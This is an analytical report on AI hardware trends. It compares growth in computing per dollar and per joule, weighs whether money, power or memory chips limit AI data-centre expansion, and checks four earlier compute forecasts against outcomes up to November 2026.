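The period covered probably matters less than the choice of chips. Epoch AI's data end in 2023, before the expensive Blackwell chips. But the launch price of Nvidia's top GPU rose quite steadily from 2007 to 2025, so the rise didn't depend on the last two years.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) also found performance growing faster per watt than the 30% a year that Epoch AI reported per dollar, which reversed the order in its 2023 study. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two rates may not count the same operations. Epoch AI had also changed how it priced chips by then, and now divides the cost of a complete eight-GPU server, including its internal network hardware, by eight.

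It is fairly well established that computing per joule grew faster than computing per dollar for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, measured at launch prices, from 2007 to 2025. For GPUs in general, it is uncertain which grew faster. Even for machine-learning chips, Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the doubling times overlap slightly (1.6 to 2.9 years for computing per dollar and 2.7 to 3.3 years for computing per watt). For whole AI supercomputers, the two measures grew at nearly the same rate. One reason the GPU result doesn't carry over to whole systems is that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to a figure that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite.

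Computing per dollar may also have recently begun to grow faster than computing per joule. On Epoch AI's scale, a buyer who moved from H100s in early 2023 to GB300s in late 2025 got about 1.9 times as much FP8 speed per dollar. The standalone version of that chip, the B300, has 1.45 times as much FP8 speed per rated watt as the H100.

### One line across a break

The doubling times in the last table all come from straight lines fitted to many years of data on a logarithmic scale, which assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate changed, the line can be wrong about both the current rate and the current level.

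If the TOP500 leader's speed had grown by exactly 94% a year for the twenty years to 2013 and 38% a year for the next thirteen, a least-squares line through the whole period would rise 73% a year. The line would run below the data in the middle and above them at both ends, and in 2026 it would be about five times as high as the leader's speed. If growth continued at 38%, extending the line to 2036 would overestimate the leader's speed almost fiftyfold, and even a four-year forecast would be more than ten times too high.

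A trend line can fit the data closely and still have this problem. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, release date alone explains 92% of the variation in FP16 speed per watt (on a logarithmic scale), and the fitted line rises about 55% a year. Between the H100 of 2022 and the B300 of 2025, FP16 speed per watt grew only 13% a year. The fitted rate includes the jump from Tensor Cores midway through the period. The 13% is also unrepresentative, because it depends on two chips and Nvidia put much of the B300's improvement into FP4, but a forecast of FP16 speed per watt for 2028 should not assume 55% annual growth.

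Fitting separate lines before and after a break avoids the problem, but each line has fewer points and a wider margin of error. Anyone who looks at noisy data before choosing the date can also find a break that isn't there. The split is more credible if there is an independent reason to expect a change at that date, as there was when heat began to limit clock speeds.

The cause of a break also determines whether to extrapolate the growth rate before it or after it. Supply voltages have barely changed in twenty years, so the slower efficiency growth since 2000 is a better guide than Koomey's original rate. The stall in computing per dollar in 2023 and early 2024 ended when Blackwell chips arrived in volume. Extrapolating from the stall alone would have predicted 6% growth over the following year, when computing per dollar roughly doubled.

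## Whether money or power limits AI computing

Forecasters disagree about whether AI companies are short of money or electricity, and so about whether to extrapolate computing per dollar or per joule. In 2026 some argued that memory chips were scarcer than either.

### The smaller of two limits

If money and power are the two inputs, the one that runs out first is the binding constraint, and the speed a builder can reach is

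attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (budget × FLOP/s per dollar) and (power × FLOP/s per watt)

Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus had about $7 billion of hardware in March 2025. Its peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 300 megawatts is equivalent to 29 billion FLOP/s per dollar and 670 billion FLOP/s per watt. Suppose another builder has $10 billion for the same hardware and a 300-megawatt connection. The money would pay for 2.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but the connection could run only 2.0 × 10²⁰. The builder would match Colossus with $3 billion left over, so power would limit its computing.

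Dividing watts by dollars gives the same answer more quickly. Colossus needed 0.043 watts for each dollar of hardware, and this builder has only 0.03, so power is the limit. With $5 billion and the same connection, the builder would have 0.06 watts per dollar. Money would then be the limit, and 86 megawatts would go unused.

Whether money or power runs out first depends on the cost of hardware, which outsiders can only estimate. Pilz and colleagues expect their cost figures to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. If Colossus's hardware actually cost $21 billion, it needed only 0.014 watts per dollar, and at that ratio the builder with $10 billion would run out of money before using half of the power connection.

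The $7 billion also excludes the building, which Pilz and colleagues estimate costs about $10 billion per gigawatt, or $3 billion for a site this size. If the $10 billion also had to cover the building, the builder would run out of money and power at the same time.

### The electricity bill and the cost of waiting

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. In its model of a one-gigawatt American data centre, Epoch AI uses a tariff of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average of industrial prices weighted towards the states with the most data-centre projects. At that price, drawing 300 megawatts continuously for a year costs $219 million. Colossus's hardware loses $2.3 billion of value a year if it lasts three years, or $1 billion a year if it lasts seven. Electricity therefore costs 9% to 22% as much as depreciation, and less in practice because chips don't always draw full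 power.

Epoch AI's model also counts the building, staff, taxes and the cost of capital, and gives a total of $8.5 billion a year for the one-gigawatt site. It has the equipment drawing 71% of its maximum on average and the building adding 14%, so the electricity bill is

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

or 7% of the total. Tripling the tariff would raise the total by only 14%.

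A one-month delay in connecting a site to power costs as much as 13 months of electricity. If the servers and building are ready but the power connection is late, the owner saves the cost of electricity but still pays for almost everything else, about $660 million a month. This somewhat overstates the cost for a careful builder, who would order chips to arrive when the power does, but it explains why developers seem to care so little about the price of electricity. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes developers as focused entirely on "speed-to-power", the time a site takes to get electricity, which matters far more to them than the price of power or access to land.

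Power can therefore be a small expense and still limit what gets built. For the same reason, an efficient chip is most valuable where power is limited. Suppose a new chip does the same work with 30% less power. On the one-gigawatt site, it would save about $180 million a year, or 2% of the total cost. If the site's power connection were already full, the same chip would allow 43% more computing.

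### Waiting for the grid

Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint, based on whether the world could supply the chips, money and power for the machine they projected for 2030. The machine would need two million chips, between 1% and 27% of a year's global output, which is feasible even at the top of that range. Its $200 billion hardware cost looked plausible beside the spending that companies had announced, such as OpenAI's plan to put up to $500 billion into its Stargate project over four years. But it would also need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors, and no industrial site had ever used that much.

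The state of the American grid gives considerable support to the view that power limits AI computing. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, CSIS reports waits of up to seven years for a power supply. Nvidia's chips typically last three to six years, so the wait can be longer than the life of the chips. Texas's grid operator expects to fall short of demand in the summer of 2028, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*. In 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to cover its projected demand.

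Builders make the same complaint. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that his company was short of power rather than GPUs, according to the newsletter ruima. GPUs would sit idle without a powered building to house them. In April 2026 the head of a cloud company told the Wall Street Journal that all the power available through 2026 was already "spoken for", as Tech Brew (2026) reported. Both executives know their own sites well, but they also have an interest in complaining about power, since doing so may bring faster permits or cheaper electricity.

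### Buying power at a premium

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) makes the best case that power isn't the limit. US electricity supply has hardly grown for four decades, and people usually cite this to show that America can't build power plants. But if demand had outgrown supply, prices should have risen. Real electricity prices have stayed roughly flat for twenty years, so Epoch AI concludes that supply grew little because Americans didn't want much more power.

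Epoch AI then assumes that American AI will need 100 gigawatts by 2030, above its own range of 30 to 80, and examines where that power could come from. The table compares the headline figures with what data centres could use. The usable figure for gas is a rough calculation based on two discounts that Epoch AI mentions. Turbine makers get only 20–40% of their revenue from the United States, and grid planners count on only about 80% of a gas plant's capacity at peak times.

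| Source of power, to 2030 | Headline figure, gigawatts | Usable by American data centres, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from two of the three largest makers | over 200 | about 32–64 |
| Solar panels at the 2024 rate of installation | 200 | about 40 |
| Data centres cutting their use when the grid is busiest | 76–126 | 76–126 |

Gas and solar together could supply between 72 and 104 gigawatts, but only if data centres took every turbine and panel. Epoch AI's case therefore also depends on either more turbines or spare grid capacity. AI companies could outbid other buyers and order more turbines than manufacturers now plan to build, which is plausible, since AI accounted for 65% of recent orders at Siemens, one of the manufacturers. Or data centres could cut their power use for a few dozen hours a year, when air conditioning use is highest, and use the grid's spare capacity the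 rest of the time. The 76-gigawatt estimate requires them to give up only 0.25% of their yearly consumption. Google has agreed to do this in Indiana and Tennessee, but nobody has tried it at close to 100 gigawatts, and Epoch AI admits that the estimate may be too optimistic.

Willingness to pay is the most important part of the argument. Chips in a frontier data centre cost about ten times as much as its power, so a company that can afford the chips can afford expensive power too. Small gas turbines derived from jet engines can cost over 50% more than large, efficient ones, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48. xAI ran its site on rented gas turbines before it had a grid connection. Epoch AI concluded that power shortages would delay data centres by months, not years.

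Events since then have mostly gone the way Epoch AI expected. American developers had proposed more than 130 gigawatts of on-site generation by May 2026, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026), although it costs more than grid power. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, forecast that by 2028 more than half of each year's new American data centres would generate their own power. By September, Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, were tracking 75 gigawatts of firm orders for such equipment. Firm orders are much better evidence than proposals, but they do not mean the plants are running.

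These figures support both sides. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues regard on-site power as the only way for the largest companies to get what they need, because the grid can't add capacity fast enough. S&P Global starts from the same shortage and infers that data centres will get their power anyway and pay a premium to whoever delivers it quickly. The crux is whether money can buy power in time. If it can, power becomes one more item in the budget, and the formula changes to

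attainable FLOP/s = budget / (hardware cost per FLOP/s + cost per watt × watts per FLOP/s)

Colossus needed $35 of hardware and 1.5 watts of power for each teraFLOP/s. If building and connection cost $10 per watt, power adds $15, and $10 billion buys 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If hurried construction and private generators doubled the cost to $20 per watt, the same budget would buy 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 23% less. A builder who can't get power at any price gets no computing from the budget. Epoch AI thinks most builders can get power by paying more, while CSIS thinks many can't get it at any price.

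### How long the money lasts

If companies can pay to get around the grid, they are limited by how long they can keep paying. The Information called capital, not computing, the main bottleneck, and cited Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. At that price, the 156 gigawatts that McKinsey projects for 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. The article introduced a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which buy GPUs and rent them out. Such companies would probably run out of credit well before Microsoft or Google, so their experience doesn't show what limits the whole industry.

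Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic to test whether money limits AI computing. Anthropic announced a $50 billion computing programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Investors later lent almost the whole amount. They committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and lent $15.2 billion to build five data centres with a combined 1.43 gigawatts.

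A company set up for the purpose borrows the money for the TPUs, buys them and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can fall back on the machines, and for $30 billion of the debt also on Broadcom, which helps to make them and would cover part of the loss. The largest part of the debt Broadcom supports, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The remaining $4.5 billion has no support from Broadcom and pays 8.5%. The gap is surprisingly small for a loan to a company with so short a record, and part of it exists because the lenders of the $4.5 billion are also last in line for repayment.

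Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the main limit on AI computing in the near term. The evidence for this is strong for a programme of this size but weaker for much larger ones. Most of the lending is guaranteed by Broadcom and Google, which profit from the deployment but can't guarantee unlimited amounts. Anthropic's revenue rose fivefold within months, to more than $47 billion a year by May 2026, so nobody has yet seen how lenders would behave after a disappointing year.

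Companies as a group have less room to increase spending than one company's loans suggest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to fund further growth in spending from savings, lenders or shareholders. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US output in the first quarter, double its earlier share.

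Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains when money would be the limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing was growing about 4-fold a year and the world's about 3-fold. The leading laboratories could therefore grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. If the two companies started at 20% and both grew at OpenAI's rate while the world total kept growing 3-fold a year, they would hold about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five.

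After that they could grow only as fast as the total. Sustaining 4-fold growth would then require worldwide AI spending to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI expects that spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027, two doublings would take it to $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

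### Packaging, then memory

Chip supply could also be the limit, and the formula can include it as a third term, the number of chips available multiplied by the speed of each. The reported bottleneck has changed several times. In March 2024, *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros) found that a shortage of data-centre capacity, not chips, was holding back AI construction. By late 2024 the tightest input was advanced packaging, which stayed tight into early 2025, according to Epoch AI.

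Packaging then began to catch up with demand. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites estimates by the research firm TrendForce that the shortfall at TSMC, which does most of this work, would narrow from about 20% of demand early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. Deliveries of AI chips did not get faster, because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had become the scarce part. By Epoch AI's estimate, memory rose from 52% to 63% of component spending by the four largest chip designers between early 2024 and the end of 2025. That rise is weaker evidence of a shortage than the delivery times, because it could come from more memory on each chip as well as from higher prices.

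During a chip shortage, a single company can usually get more chips by paying more, so money limits how many it gets. When the whole industry spends more, only the price changes. If memory makers could supply only enough HBM for ten million chips in a year, doubling every buyer's budget would raise prices without adding any chips. Computing per dollar would fall, as it did for people who rented GPUs in 2026.

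### Were chips waiting for power?

If power were the tightest limit, chips should pile up in warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were running if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six. The gap of four to eight million comes from the assumed delay, not from a count of idle chips. When sales grow this fast, even a normal installation time leaves a large share of all chips ever sold waiting to be installed. CoreWeave's installation time fell from about three months to weeks during 2025, whereas a worsening power shortage at that company should have lengthened it.

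We can't tell from the best-known estimate of AI's power use whether money or power is the limit, either. Epoch AI estimated about 30 gigawatts worldwide for 2025 by multiplying each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networks and cooling. That is the power all those chips would need, so the estimate would be the same even if a third of them had not been installed.

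The size of the largest sites is more informative. Since mid-2024 the record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months and the record for computing every seven, according to Epoch AI. Power has therefore grown 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, which implies that efficiency has risen about 43% a year, close to Epoch AI's separate estimate of 40% for AI hardware. In early 2025 Pilz and colleagues knew of no campus above one gigawatt, but by November 2026 New Carlisle had exceeded it. Power had evidently not stopped the largest sites from growing.

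Even so, sites might have grown faster with more power. We also can't infer much from this about 2027 and 2028. The largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, so those that opened in 2026 had mostly arranged their power by 2025. Any effect of the grid shortages that builders complained about in 2026 would appear later.

Memory prices are a better test. They rose severalfold in 2026, and ITPro was still reporting shortages in November. If many finished chips had been waiting for electricity, buyers would have had little reason to order more, and demand for memory would have weakened. Some of the memory was surely ordered for sites that will open later, but the evidence suggests that in 2026 memory limited the world's AI computing at least as tightly as power did.

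### One site, one company, one country, the world

Part of the disagreement over whether money or power limits AI computing comes from claims about different scales and time periods. At a single site, power is usually the limit over the next year, because the owner can get more chips much sooner than the utility can enlarge the connection, though some sites avoid this by installing generators. Over five years, power is less of a limit because a builder can choose another location.

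A large company can get around its own power limits by renting someone else's computers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on computing in 2025. The deal gave Anthropic chips that already had power and buildings, but it didn't add to the world's total computing capacity. OpenAI's capacity, also mostly rented, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Money has limited companies like these more than power has, because existing capacity goes to whoever pays most.

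Power grids would limit AI computing much sooner in some countries than in others. In the United States, Epoch AI considers more than 50 gigawatts of AI capacity plausible by 2030, approaching 5% of the country's generating capacity. The 30 gigawatts that the world's AI chips needed in 2025 would be about 25% of generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Those three countries are nowhere near that scale at present. All of Europe's large publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

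China has more trouble getting good chips than getting power. It adds power plants faster than the United States does, but American export controls keep the best chips out, and its own chips use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. More electricity would do little for China's AI computing until it has more and better chips, so neither computing per joule nor grid size is a good basis for forecasting how much AI computing China will have.

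Over the next year, how much AI computing the world can add depends on the equipment, mainly memory, that factories already plan to make and on the sites now under construction. More money can redirect these but can't increase them much. Over five years, manufacturers can build memory factories and turbine plants, utilities can extend the grid, and developers can put data centres where power is plentiful. All of this costs money, so the main limit over that period is more likely to be how much investors will spend, which depends on what AI earns. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on the largest machine, but they also say that all the trends ultimately depend on AI being valuable enough to pay for them. Their claim about power concerns one campus and Epoch AI's concerns the national total, so both could be right.

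### Getting more from a fixed supply

The simplest way for a builder with spare money but no spare power to get more computing is to buy more chips and run each one more slowly. In the Kuma cluster, limiting each GPU to 450 watts instead of 700 reduced speed by 11% and power use by about 29%. If Colossus's chips behaved the same way, 300 megawatts could run 283,000 of them instead of 200,000. The site would do 26% more computing, and the hardware would cost about $9.9 billion.

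The builder in the first example, with $10 billion and 300 megawatts, would therefore do better than Colossus by accepting 11% less computing per dollar. The real gain could be larger or smaller, because Kuma ran HPL in FP64 and AI training uses the chips differently. Choosing a more expensive, more efficient chip would have a similar effect, but buyers have seldom faced that choice, because each recent Nvidia generation has delivered more computing than the last, both per dollar and per watt.

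A second option is to remove old chips before they wear out and give their power to new ones. Nvidia's B300 does 1.45 times as many FP8 operations per rated watt as the H100. Replacing 200,000 H100s with B300s that draw the same power would give the site the computing of 290,000 H100s, but the owner would pay for all 290,000 and gain only 90,000. If the new chips are *r* times as efficient as the old ones, each unit of added computing costs

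*r* / (*r* − 1)

times as much as it would at a new site with its own power, before counting the cost of that site. For the B300 and the H100 the factor is 3.2. At recent prices, chips with the FP8 speed of one H100 cost roughly $17,000, so replacement would cost about $56,000 for each H100's worth of added computing. Building a new site costs about $11,000 for each H100's worth and the chips another $17,000, which makes $28,000.

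Early retirement therefore makes sense only where a new site is unobtainable or years away, or where someone will pay well for the old chips. The case is stronger for older chips. The A100 does so much less computing per watt that its factor is about 1.6, so an owner limited by power should replace A100s first. In 2026 xAI rented out Colossus 1 instead of emptying it and kept expanding Colossus 2, and owners of H100s elsewhere renewed their rental contracts. These choices are consistent with a shortage of working chips at a time when new sites could still get power.

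The third option is to divide a training run among several sites, so that no single grid connection has to supply all the power. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange their proposed changes to the model and apply the average, which keeps the copies identical. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a 10-gigawatt run that uses spare capacity at 23 existing gas power plants, an average of about 435 megawatts each, joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. It concluded that the run was technically feasible.

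Light takes about 24 milliseconds to cross 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so the distance between sites matters little if each training step lasts several seconds. Sharing a very large model's updates among all the sites at every step is harder and requires a dedicated network. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they train models across distant sites on a large scale.

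Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5, respectively, on several AI supercomputers at once. If more companies do the same, the size of the largest single machine will be a less reliable guide to the size of the largest training run. Pilz and colleagues suggest measuring each company's total computing instead.

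## How earlier forecasts built on these measures turned out

Anyone who extrapolates one measure of computing has to make assumptions about spending and power use. Four published forecasts are specific enough to check. In 2008 a US government study examined when a computer could reach one exaFLOP/s. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra projected how fast the price of AI training would fall. In 2022 Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* estimated when GPU speed would stop growing, and in 2025 Pilz and colleagues projected the largest AI supercomputer of 2030.

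| Forecast | Measure extrapolated | Assumption about the rest | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exascale, 2008 | Speed of the TOP500 leader | Power and budgets would keep rising | Four years late |
| Cotra, 2020 | Computing per dollar | Spending on the largest training run would grow slowly after 2025 | Price slightly pessimistic, spending far too low so far |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | FP32 speed of one GPU | Constant prices, no matrix units | Undecided until 2027–2035 |
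| Pilz and colleagues, 2025 | Speed, chips, cost and power, each separately | Nothing would interrupt any of the four trends | Slightly ahead after 20 months |

These cases are illustrations, and four well-known forecasts can't show how often such forecasts fail.

### Exascale

In June 2008 Roadrunner became the first machine on the TOP500 to pass one petaFLOP/s. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, wanted a thousandfold improvement by 2015, and Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led a study of whether it was possible. The target machine would fill the same floor space as a 2008 supercomputer and use at most 20 megawatts.

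Kogge and Dally (2022), in *Frontier vs the Exascale Report*, compared the study with what happened and put Frontier's arrival seven years after DARPA's date and four years after the date given by extending the TOP500 curve. Roadrunner ran at 1.03 petaFLOP/s, and the leader's speed was growing 94% a year, so the curve would have reached one exaFLOP/s after 10.4 years, in late 2018. Kothe (2023), in *Exascale Reflections*, dates Frontier's debut to May 2022, at 1.1 exaFLOP/s.

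A forecast based on energy efficiency would have been wrong by about as much. Running one exaFLOP/s on 20 megawatts requires 50 billion FLOP per joule, roughly a hundred times what Roadrunner achieved. At the original pace of Koomey's law, a hundredfold gain takes 10.4 years, which also gives late 2018. At the slower pace Koomey found for the years after 2000, it would have taken until 2025, and the real machine arrived between the two dates.

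Kogge's team designed a hypothetical machine from the technology they expected in 2013, rather than relying on either curve. It had 166 million simple processor cores and would have needed 67 megawatts, more than three times the allowed power, at an efficiency of 14.9 billion FLOP per joule. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs Frontier, the team concluded that exascale would not happen unless supercomputer technology changed course. Geist, who worked on Frontier there, says people seriously doubted in 2009 that exascale systems were possible.

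The engineering estimate was largely accurate. Summit reached 14.7 billion FLOP per joule in 2018, almost exactly the efficiency of the hypothetical machine, but three years later than Kogge's team had in mind. Frontier reached 52.2 billion in 2022, so it drew about 21 megawatts for its first score of 1.102 exaFLOP/s. At exactly one exaFLOP/s it would have drawn about 19 megawatts, which meets the 20-megawatt target seven years late.

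Someone could have built an exascale machine in 2018, the year forecast from the curve. Kogge and Dally point out that a machine 6.7 times the size of Summit would have sustained about one exaFLOP/s on about 67 megawatts. Pilz and colleagues put Summit's cost at about $200 million and Frontier's at $600 million. If cost and speed both scaled in proportion to size, the enlarged Summit would have cost around $1.3 billion. No agency was willing to pay twice Frontier's price and supply three times its power.

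The four-year error therefore came mostly from an unstated assumption about power and budgets. Between Roadrunner and Frontier, speed rose a little over a thousandfold, with efficiency improving more than 100-fold and power use rising almost tenfold. The TOP500 curve before 2013 reflected larger machines as well as better chips, so extending it meant assuming that owners would keep accepting larger electricity bills, which the 20-megawatt cap ruled out.

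DARPA had wanted a thousandfold improvement in more than arithmetic. By Kogge and Dally's count, memory capacity per FLOP/s has fallen more than tenfold since 2008 and memory bandwidth per FLOP/s more than threefold. They conclude that Frontier reached exascale for programs dominated by arithmetic but not for those dominated by memory. The 2008 study correctly predicted flat clock speeds, stacked memory and the energy cost of moving data. It did not foresee that CPUs would be combined with GPUs, that short number formats would become important, or that a 500-watt chip could be cooled.

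Supercomputers took 14 years to go from petascale to exascale, and another 14 would put the next milestone, one zettaFLOP/s (10²¹ floating-point operations per second), in 2036. Kogge and Dally instead started from the energy of one FP64 operation, which they expect to fall from about 10 picojoules to 2 or 3 (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules). At that level, the arithmetic circuits of a zettascale machine would draw 2 to 3 gigawatts, not counting the power needed to move data, so they call the goal infeasible. The TOP500 leader's growth since 2013 also suggests that 2036 is too early. At 38% a year, LineShine's successors would reach a zettaFLOP/s around 2045.

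### The price of AI training

Cotra's report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, asked when a company could afford a training run big enough to produce AI with an economic effect like that of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the computing such a run might need from comparisons with the human brain, and then projected how much computing the largest project could buy:

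computing in the largest run = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed in her central estimate that FLOP per dollar would double about every 2.5 years and level off at about a million times its 2020 level. She also assumed that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that this cost would then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the US economy.

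Her assumption that computing per dollar doubles every 2.5 years has held up well against the measured doubling times, which are 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 1.7 to 2.1 years for AI chips. Over five years, computing per dollar grows by a factor of 4 at her rate and 7.7 if it doubles every 1.7 years, so a forecaster who used her rate would be too low by only a factor of about two.

Spending matters much more. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.41-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cottier and others, which found that the total cost of training frontier models had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies spending by 5.7 and the second by 80, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of 14.

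It is too early to say which rate will hold to 2030. Cotra expected spending to rise rapidly up to 2025 and more slowly after that, and she was right to expect some slowdown eventually. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending has grown 3- to 4-fold a year with no sign of a slowdown so far, although those totals cover all of a company's computing and not just its largest training run. Cotra stated her assumption about budgets openly, but it still accounts for most of the error in her forecast.

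Nobody can test the limit of a millionfold improvement in FLOP per dollar for decades, because it is about 20 doublings away. FLOP per dollar would reach it around 2070 at Cotra's rate, or around 2054 with a doubling time of 1.7 years. But the limit looks too high if today's transistor technology stays in use, because the cost of electricity would stop FLOP per dollar from rising that far.

An H100 running at full power for four years uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, which cost about $2,000 at the industrial price in Epoch AI's data-centre model. The chip itself costs about $26,000. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate is that CMOS chips can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as they were in 2023. At that limit, the electricity for the same amount of computing would cost about $10. Even if the chip were free, the total cost would therefore fall from $28,000 to $10, a factor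 of about 2,800, well short of a million. A forecast based only on price can exceed what an energy limit allows, because electricity is too small a part of today's costs to noticeably affect the trend.

### A ceiling on GPU speed

In 2022, Epoch AI projected the speed of a single GPU using a model fitted to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Its researchers found that transistor size and the number of processor cores explained almost all the growth in speed.

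They then set a limit on each. They assumed that transistors would stop shrinking somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nanometres, most likely around 2030. After that, designers could add cores only by using fewer transistors in each. They would reach the minimum around 2033, because no GPU in the data had fewer than about 600,000 transistors per core. In a thousand runs of the model with different values for these limits, performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in FP32.

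The forecast covers ordinary cores and excludes Tensor Cores, so neither the A100 nor the B300 refutes it. The A100 of 2020 did 1.56 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit operations a second on its Tensor Cores, which would put it within the forecast range two years before the forecast appeared. Nvidia's B300 does 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FP16 operations a second, more than twice the top of the range.

Performance on ordinary cores has grown slowly. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, peaks at about 83 trillion FP32 operations a second, and its successor, the RTX 5090 of January 2025, at about 105 trillion. That is growth of about 11% a year, compared with the long-run average of 28% for AI chips that Pilz and colleagues cite. The RTX 5090 has just passed the low end of the range. The best gaming card would reach the high end in 2034 if growth returned to 28% a year, but not until the 2040s at 11%.

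Two gaming cards are weak evidence, and Nvidia made both with the same generation of transistors. The slow growth could mean that the plateau is close, or that Nvidia has been using the space on its chips for matrix units. The physical limits are also in dispute. Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate that transistor density could still improve 20- to 100-fold, and *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a later essay, argues that claimed limits often greatly understate how much shrinking is possible in theory. Epoch AI's researchers listed stacking circuits in three dimensions among the things they had left out.

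The model also left out prices. In a discussion under *Predicting GPU performance*, a forum version of the work, the researchers explained that they had wanted to forecast FLOP/s per dollar but found future prices hard to estimate. They still converted their forecast to 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use.

The conversion to FLOP per dollar seems to be a mistake. A GPU that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years does about 10²² FLOP in total, so the published figures are per GPU. At $10,000 per GPU, a dollar would buy 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H200 already does about 4 × 10¹⁸ FP16 operations per dollar in three years on its matrix units. Anyone who took the published figure as a ceiling on computing per dollar would expect thousands of times more room for progress than the model supports.

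The 2022 projection of FP32 speed on ordinary cores has not yet proved wrong, but even if it turns out to be correct, we could infer little from it about AI computing.

### The AI supercomputer of 2030

Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, and multiplied each of its properties five times by that property's yearly growth factor:

- Speed: 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s × 2.5⁵ = 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in FP16
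- Chips: 200,000 × 1.6⁵ = 2.1 million
- Hardware cost: $7 billion × 1.9⁵ = $173 billion, which they round to $200 billion
- Power: 300 megawatts × 2.0⁵ = 9.6 gigawatts, which they give as 9

These forecasters describe their method as simplistic. Unlike the others, they give a number for every resource, so anyone can check each number separately. The projection runs to June 2030, and only 20 of its 63 months had passed by November 2026.

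Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is a misleading check on the power forecast, because it ranks sites by IT power, which leaves out cooling and power conversion, while Pilz and colleagues count the power of the whole facility. The ranking puts Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, and yearly doubling from 300 megawatts gives 952 megawatts by November 2026, but the match is a coincidence.

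Pilz and colleagues list Frontier at 40 megawatts, although it drew only 21 during its first HPL run. The TOP500 reports average power during the benchmark, so they multiply that average by 1.5 to estimate peak power, then multiply again to account for the building's overhead.

A fair comparison needs either IT power or facility power on both sides. Pilz and colleagues assumed 10% overhead for 2025, which gives Colossus about 273 megawatts of IT power. For sites like Colossus 2, Epoch AI's default peak overhead is 40%, which gives about 1,320 megawatts for the facility. The table compares the trend with Colossus 2. The cost and power figures come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), and the chip count assumes all its chips are Blackwells with the FP8 speed of a B300.

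| Quantity | Colossus, March 2025 | Trend to November 2026 | Colossus 2, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, H100-equivalents | 200,000 | 920,000 | 1,112,000 |
| AI chips | 200,000 | 440,000 | about 490,000 |
| IT power, megawatts | 273 | 870 | 946 |
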